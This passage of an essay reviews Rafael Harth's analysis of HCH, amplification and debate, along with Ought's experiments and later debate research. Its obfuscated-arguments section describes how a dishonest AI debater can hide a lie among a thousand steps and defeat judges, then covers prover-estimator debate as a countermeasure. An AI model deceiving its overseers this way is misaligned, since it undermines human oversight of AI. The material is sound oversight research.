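If f(t) is the progress after t questions, then f(t) = f(t − 1) + c·f(t − 1), and starting from 1 this gives

f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ.

If c = 0.1 and the node asks one question a minute, after 60 questions she has multiplied her progress by 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300. If the long thinker gains only a thousandth as much from each question, so that c = 0.0001, she needs about 57,000 questions to match that, or about 80 hours at five seconds each. A million questions would take her less than a year of full-time work and multiply her progress by about 10⁴³.

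The node's difficulty limit of 300 is also the limit for the whole tree. By induction, HCH can answer every question up to that difficulty. On a harder question, the node runs out of time even if every answer from below is perfect, so adding more levels doesn't help.

Harth assumed this model and didn't measure anything. He says that real progress is jumpy and that the formula is an approximation. It can't hold forever, because over a hundred years it would give a number with thousands of digits. But there would be a ceiling even without compounding, because if every answer added the same fixed amount, 60 answers would still have a limited total. The ceiling does depend on the assumption that answers don't become more valuable as the tree becomes able to handle harder questions. They might, since the answer to a hard question can be worth more than the answer to an easy one, but the node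 would still have to know which hard question to ask.

### Asking what to ask

The node could also ask the tree how to think about her question. Harth calls this a meta-question, for example "What is the best way to think about which present to buy?" If the tree could answer meta-questions well, she wouldn't have to build up the understanding herself.

Harth argues that if people think by alternating between questions and answers, and the questions improve only because of the earlier answers, then finding the perfect question should be about as hard as solving the problem. He gives his experience of writing the sequence as evidence. Two of his early posts were "Target systems", on what it is that a question concerns, and "Dependency Graphs". Neither turned out to be a good subproblem, and he says he wouldn't have realised this without writing them. This is one person's experience of one project,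 but most people who have written something long will recognise it.

The tree could alternate more often if a node, at the end of her hour, wrote down everything she had found out and asked someone below her to carry on from there. That person could do the same, and since an HCH tree can have any number of levels, a long enough chain of people could switch between asking and solving as many times as the long thinker does. Harth considers meta-questions that include what the node has already figured out, but he objects that they are difficult to write and that they go against the spirit of factored cognition, which is supposed to use independent tasks. The second objection is about whether HCH would still count as factored cognition, and HCH could work even if it didn't. The first is serious, because whether the chain solves the alternating problem depends on how much each person can pass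 on in writing.

### The translation problem and strong-HCH

Harth's translation problem is that nodes have to translate anything they learn into text, or whatever other format the scheme uses, before other nodes can use it. If a subtree works on a question for 1,000 hours, the node who asked only reads a message, which isn't the same as having thought for 1,000 hours herself.

A person who delegates a question in HCH doesn't gain the skill that comes from working on it. Someone who works through hundreds of examples may develop a new primitive, but can't pass it on in a message. Context also gets lost in both directions. Suppose a node asks q, and the person answering it asks someone else q′ along the way. The answer to q′ may matter more for the overall problem than the answer to q, but the top node never sees it. Harth believes that Ideal Debate, one of the main ideas of his sequence,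 started as a footnote, which a helper reporting on the original topic might easily have left out.

Because communication is poor, nodes also get little help finding their next question and have to find it within their own hour. HCH can therefore work only if the difficulty of finding that question is limited, whatever the problem. Harth doubts that it is, because people get stuck for long periods, which wouldn't happen if they could always find a useful next subproblem quickly. When he is stuck, he is waiting for another angle on the whole problem rather than for his brain to solve a subproblem. He speculates that finding the decomposition may be *most* of the work, and this part doesn't seem to decompose.

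These doubts concern weak-HCH, in which every question goes to a fresh copy who knows only what the message contains. Christiano regards strong-HCH as the normal version. In strong-HCH, a node can ask the same person further questions, and a message can include a pointer to someone else in the tree, such as a person who has already studied part of the problem. Harth later considered it a mistake not to have focused more on strong-HCH. He thinks it fixes the loss of context but not the other problems. That seems roughly right for skill, since consulting someone doesn't help much if nobody in the tree has had time to become good at the subject.

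Even the repair to context may be incomplete, for a reason Steven Byrnes gave in a comment on *Hiding Complexity*. Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, pictures understanding as many small routines that mostly sit idle until something triggers them. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other routines activate when an exception comes up, such as file paths. Byrnes compares this to a team meeting where someone sits quietly until a colleague proposes an idea she tried last week, then says that it failed. In factored cognition, people arrive at the meeting, present a report and leave. Strong-HCH lets the others call her back, but one of them has to realise that she has something to add, which she would have noticed herself if she had stayed. Harth replied that he had come to similar conclusions by a different route, and that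 the problem might still be solvable.

### A tree of 2¹⁰⁰ people

Harth tentatively concluded that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent, provided it can't use brute force. Shah, who summarised the sequence for his newsletter, agreed with most of it but wasn't convinced by this proviso. Amplification aims to approximate a massive tree, perhaps with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) people. Shah didn't expect the reasoning of so many people, or even of a billion, to look anything like one person's. Methods closer to brute force seemed much more feasible to him at that size. For example, a person in the tree who can't tell which of a million questions is the right one could have all of them tried.

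Amplification never has to employ these people. As Shah explains in the Future of Life Institute interview, each round of amplification and distillation adds one level to the tree that the model approximates. If each person consults two others, a tree with 99 levels below the top has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 people in it, so 99 rounds would be enough if distillation were perfect. Because it isn't, Shah guessed that the process might take 100 times as many rounds, which he still found reasonable.

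Harth accepts that literal HCH could search through every possible decomposition, but he rules this out because a trained model couldn't emulate it, just as it couldn't emulate perfect chess. The clearest case is a search for a secret key among 2⁹⁹ possible ones, when you can recognise the right key only by trying it. Each person splits her range of keys equally between two others, until everyone at the bottom has a single key to try. This tree certainly finds the key, but no fast model could, because there is no shortcut to learn. Assuming "perfect distillation" ignores this difficulty, and a hundred times as many rounds wouldn't make the search feasible for a model.

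Other searches do have shortcuts. A tree might try a million approaches to a proof, and a model that trains on the results might learn which kinds of approach tend to work, much as a chess program can learn to judge a position without playing out every continuation. The model would then get most of the benefit of the search with a tiny fraction of the computation. So the dispute is about how much of a huge search a fast model can learn to skip, which surely differs between problems. Neither Harth nor Shah offers evidence about the problems that matter most. Shah's point weakens Harth's conclusion, because "no brute force" excludes too much if it also covers searches that a model could learn to shorten. But it doesn't show that HCH gets past the ceiling on the problems where understanding is the hard part.

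### What debate avoids

The alternating problem doesn't arise in debate, because the first agent already understands the problem and starts with the best explanation it can find. The judge never has to come up with a subquestion. Translation is still an issue, since the agents have to put their arguments into words, and Harth didn't know how much this would matter with very intelligent agents. The judge can't learn many new primitives during a debate either, but Harth thought the judge might not need to, because following an argument seemed to require only a limited set of skills. In formal logic, a few basic operations are enough to write out any proof, though the skills needed to find one aren't limited in this way.

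He illustrates this with the second of his three problems. R⁷ is the space of lists of seven real numbers, and an operator T on it is a linear map that turns each list into another. I is the operator that leaves everything unchanged. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every list into zeros. Harth splits the proof that T² + T + I is never nilpotent into seven claims, which in slightly corrected form are:

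1. There is a real number λ and a nonzero v in R⁷ such that Tv = λv. (λ is an eigenvalue of T.)
2. (T² + T + I)v = (λ² + λ + 1)v.
3. λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.
4. If α stands for this number, then α > 0.
5. Claims 1 to 4 imply that (T² + T + I)v = αv, which isn't zero.
6. Claim 5 implies that applying T² + T + I to v a total of k times gives αᵏv, which is never zero.
7. Claims 1 to 6 imply that T² + T + I is not nilpotent.

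The correction is to a line where Harth wrote αv > 0, which makes no sense when v is a list of seven numbers. Under the strict rules of Ideal Debate, the second agent could have won by pointing to that line, even though the proof is sound.

A judge can check claim 3 with school algebra by multiplying out the square, without knowing what an operator is. Claim 4 is hardly more difficult, and for claim 1 she can look up the theorem that every operator on a real space of odd dimension has an eigenvalue. But the second agent chooses the claim, and it would pick one that requires the judge to know the field, such as claim 2 or claim 7. The first agent would then have to explain what "nilpotent" means and why a single v that never becomes zero is enough. Following that explanation is more work than checking a square, but far less than taking a course in linear algebra.

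Harth also gives a better split, with only three top-level claims. The first is the same as before, the second says that some α > 0 satisfies (T² + T + I)v = αv, and the third says that the first two imply the result. If the second agent challenges the second claim, the judge looks at how to construct α and doesn't need to know what it is for. If it challenges the third, she can assume that α exists.

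Harth considers the exercise relatively easy, but an HCH node who doesn't know the proof would have to think of eigenvalues herself, because the problem doesn't mention them. She could also look for something special about seven dimensions, since the problem specifies that number, when the result holds for any odd number of dimensions.

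## How readers responded and how the forecasts have fared

Harth's case against HCH comes mostly in the final post of the sequence, which drew much less response than the introduction. In February 2026, the introductory guide to amplification and debate had 76 points (LessWrong's count of readers' votes) and 15 comments, while the final post had 17 points and no comments. *Hiding Complexity* had 14 comments, the two formal posts had six and five, and the two after them had two and one. These counts are weak evidence about the arguments, because the guide is useful to anyone who wants to know what amplification and debate are, while the final post came out five weeks after the previous one and makes little sense on its own. Demski's post on debate without factored cognition, from the same winter, drew 42 comments, so people were still interested in the subject.

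Shah gave the fullest reply, posting a draft of his newsletter summary under the preface. He had enjoyed the sequence, was glad to see more analysis of what amplification and debate need, and broadly agreed with the conceptual points, apart from the ban on brute force. Harth called the summary accurate but asked for two changes. Shah had written that the judge decides whether the final statement is true or not, which Harth thought sounded too symmetrical, since an uncertain judge has to reject the statement. Harth also wanted the summary to mention that he had ended up moderately optimistic about debate. He could easily imagine having found reasons for pessimism instead, so he counted not finding them as some evidence. Shah made both changes.

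Harth seems to have said little about the subject since. In autumn 2025, the ten newest comments on his Alignment Forum profile went back about four years, and none was about factored cognition. One remark in *All of Rafael Harth's Comments + Replies*, about people playing chess against engines, is relevant to the old dispute. He says a player can make up for a lack of skill with brute force, but the amount needed grows exponentially. This fits his reason for ruling out brute force in HCH.

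### The forecasts

Harth gave an 85% probability that Ought would not get people new to a subject to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook. Each person would have at most 30 minutes and would work in a structure like strong-HCH, where they can return to the same helper. Before writing the sequence, he would have said 50 to 60%. He had no inside knowledge of Ought's plans, and said a success would mean he was wrong and would be very good news.

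He put the probability that debate won't fail because of fundamental problems, meaning problems that affect even Ideal Debate, at about 80%. He warned that this number was inflated because practical problems might make debate fail first. He gave Ideal Debate perhaps a 60% chance of working, an estimate he considered untestable.

Harth also asked Shah about human experiments, since Shah's position seemed to allow that amplification could work even if nobody could ever demonstrate the textbook result. Shah agreed. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises without extra tricks, and he didn't think Ought did either. Ought had talked from early on about getting larger trees by automating some of the splitting or by storing answers for reuse, possibly with machine learning. Shah thought Ought picked tasks that would support a case for safety if they worked, rather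 than tasks whose failure would rule out factored cognition.

If Shah is right, a failure is only weak evidence that an HCH tree can't solve such an exercise, while a success would have been much stronger evidence that it can. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the tree could solve it, and that Ought had a 10% chance of ever showing this if it could and no chance if it couldn't. When no demonstration appears, your probability that the tree can't solve it should rise from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

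### Programming in relay

The experiment closest to the one Harth had in mind had already ended when he made the forecast. From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber, working with Ought, had people write programs in relay. He and Owain Evans published the results in July 2020. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that require writing a program. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

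The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so the relay was probably much less efficient than working alone, although the work was spread unevenly and only 25 problems got more than five players. Goldhaber didn't run a rigorous comparison and couldn't tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

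A relay is a chain, so it provides little evidence about what a tree could do. But it is a fairly direct test of handing unfinished work down a chain of people, which is one way around the alternating problem. It also supports Harth's objection that the messages are difficult to write. One player remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read them. On the problem with the longest chain, 41 people worked for almost seven hours in total, but a one-line bug remained at the end because ten minutes was too short to understand the program well enough to find it.

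The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. That took ten minutes and didn't require understanding the whole problem. Factored cognition is supposed to work this way, so the relay isn't entirely evidence against HCH. Players also got better at leaving notes, labelling what the next person could skip and sometimes spending their turn tidying up. A reader suggested setting aside a turn every so often just for tidying. Practised teams might do much better, but someone in the chain would still have to understand the problem well enough to see which jobs are worth handing over.

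The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thought the result was predictable. In an August 2022 post, he argued that anyone who has worked at a company knows that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work. For example, he said, a business owner and a lawyer usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law. Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, replied that people in companies have conflicting interests, whereas an HCH tree has a shared goal and unlimited free labour. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at startups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. This weakens Dai's point about conflicting interests but not his point about free labour, which startups don't have. Wentworth called his post a rant and said it conveyed his intuitions, not his considered judgement.

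### What Ought did next

Ought found its own early experiments hard to interpret. In an August 2022 question-and-answer session, it recalled that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. Candidate tasks included essays, exam questions, film reviews and forecasts. When an experiment failed, Ought could not tell whether factored cognition was at fault or a simpler task would have worked.

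By then Ought had ten people and was building Elicit, an AI research assistant that uses factored cognition to answer questions about scientific papers. The question of whether a study was double-blind might be split into whether the participants were blinded, then whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs discuss placebos, until a small model only has to detect whether one paragraph mentions a placebo. This is a sensible split, but whoever designed it already knew what a double-blind study is, while Harth's doubts are about people who have to split a problem they don't yet understand.

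Ought's list of its work on factored cognition has a human experiment from January 2020, then nothing until two tools from September 2022 for combining calls to language models. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate company with $9 million in funding, that most of the staff had moved there, and that Ought's own operations would be "minimal for the next few years". The announcement was still the top item on Ought's updates page in January 2026. The list of factored cognition work includes nothing like the textbook demonstration, so Harth's forecast has held so far, though largely because Ought stopped running the sort of experiment that could have refuted it.

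Language models make such experiments much cheaper, since nobody has to recruit hundreds of people. In an early comparison, EleutherAI, a group that does open research on language models, gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets:

| Levels of nesting | Correct, one step at a time | Correct, answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% |

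Splitting helped at every level, and by a larger factor on the harder problems. Accuracy still fell quickly, because one wrong step is enough to make the answer wrong. GPT-3 is now very old, and the experiment doesn't test Harth's main worry, since the brackets already show how to split the problem. It also compares splitting with answering immediately, whereas Harth compares it with thinking for a long time.

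A better test would use problems with no obvious way to split them up and compare many short calls with one long stretch of reasoning, given the same amount of computation. The results would bear on both the alternating problem and the translation problem, because the short calls would work under much the same limits as HCH nodes. They still wouldn't settle his forecast about people, because a model trained on most textbooks isn't new to the subject, and its cognitive primitives may be very different from a person's.

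### Judging one step at a time

Ought's experiment from January 2020 is more relevant to debate. It tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one step (Ought, 2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The judges hadn't read the review, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

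Without any argument, the judges' median confidence was 50% for both true and false claims. With two-level arguments, and with the passing mark chosen afterwards to keep errors low, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. This is better compared with the 55% the method reached without arguments, after the same tuning, than with chance. Other passing marks gave much worse results for the two-level arguments, with accuracy as low as 55%, partly because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

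The strict setting kept out nearly all the false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Some of these had evidence too indirect for a small argument. For example, two paragraphs of a review can make it clear that a film is good even if no single sentence shows it. Ideal Debate also rejects true claims, because its judge must reject anything she isn't sure of.

Under a looser setting, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases the judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic view of history.

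In Harth's terms, the faulty item was the implication statement. The second expert couldn't expose it, because no quotation from the review could show that a link was missing. The second agent in Ideal Debate has a similar handicap, because it can only point to a statement. Ought's arguments stopped after two levels, and smaller steps might have helped. Ought proposed letting the second expert give explanations, which Ideal Debate doesn't allow.

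### Obfuscated arguments

Harth already knew of a more serious practical problem when he made his forecasts. He was "a bit disheartened" by a report that an honest debater may be unable to work out which of a dishonest debater's claims contains the lie. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate experiments at OpenAI, described the problem in an interview with Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. In the experiments, people who knew some physics debated physics problems in front of judges who knew very little.

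Some of the tricks they found could be countered. In a debate about melting icebergs, one player used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice at one point and the ice plus an air bubble at another. With AI debaters, the rules can require that a copy of the debater, saved just after it made the statement, explain what it meant. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't pick whichever meaning turns out to be convenient later.

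Barnes's team found no such remedy for obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater might split a false claim into 1,000 steps, one of which must be wrong, when neither side can tell which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but has to challenge a step at random, and 999 times out of 1,000 that step is fine and the dishonest debater wins. To the judge, this looks almost exactly like a debate about a sound argument. Barnes thought this made debate significantly less powerful than her team had hoped. She also said they hadn't robustly shown the problem by experiment, since they had mostly written such arguments and looked them over. She wouldn't be very reassured if people turned out to be bad at writing them, because models trained to win debates would probably get good at it.

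None of this contradicts Harth's theorem about debate, which assumes a second agent powerful enough to find any flaw. Because of that assumption, obfuscation counts as a practical problem in his forecast. If debate failed because of obfuscation, the failure would not count against his 80%, so the forecast is much easier to satisfy than it first appears.

Barnes raised another difficulty that is harder for Harth to answer. A model may believe something because a pattern held throughout its training, but be unable to defend the belief step by step because it doesn't remember the individual cases. This is close to what Harth says about Ramanujan and cognitive primitives, except that here the debater has the primitive. Harth argued that a judge needs only a limited set of skills to follow an argument, but that doesn't help if the debater can't give one.

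### Letting the opponent estimate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with obfuscation by changing the second agent's task. The first agent, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims as before. The second agent, Bob, only states how probable each subclaim is. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. If the argument is so confusing that neither of them can find it, Alice can't show that any particular probability is wrong, and Bob wins.

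The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using about as much computation as she does. He doesn't need much more because the proof fixes Alice's strategy and then constructs Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. The paper also proves that an honest Alice can always win, but only if she can find a *stable* split, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion.

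To see why Alice needs this, suppose an honest argument depends on all of its 1,000 steps, and Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Those probabilities are compatible with exactly one step being false every time, so the conclusion could always be false even though Bob barely doubts any step. Alice can't do much about an error of 0.1%. A seven-step argument, like Harth's proof about operators, should be safer. Bob would have to doubt each step by about 14% to get the same effect, and Alice could presumably show that this is unreasonable for a line of school algebra.

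If no stable split exists, Alice loses even when her argument is correct, because the game provides no way to distinguish it from an obfuscated false one. But she needs only one stable split, and losing with the others should train her to look for it. In the paper's example, Alice writes a large piece of software and has to supply enough tests that the code is still probably right if Bob doubts any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for human judgements, which are imprecise anyway. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The new definition limits changes in the probability of each subclaim taken by itself, whereas the original used conditional probabilities.

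This is encouraging for Harth's view of debate, although it applies to a different game from the one he analysed. Prover-estimator debate requires less of the opponent than Ideal Debate does, but the tree must also be stable and one that Alice can find. Nobody has shown how many important questions have such a tree. Most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in these experiments that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard question sets.
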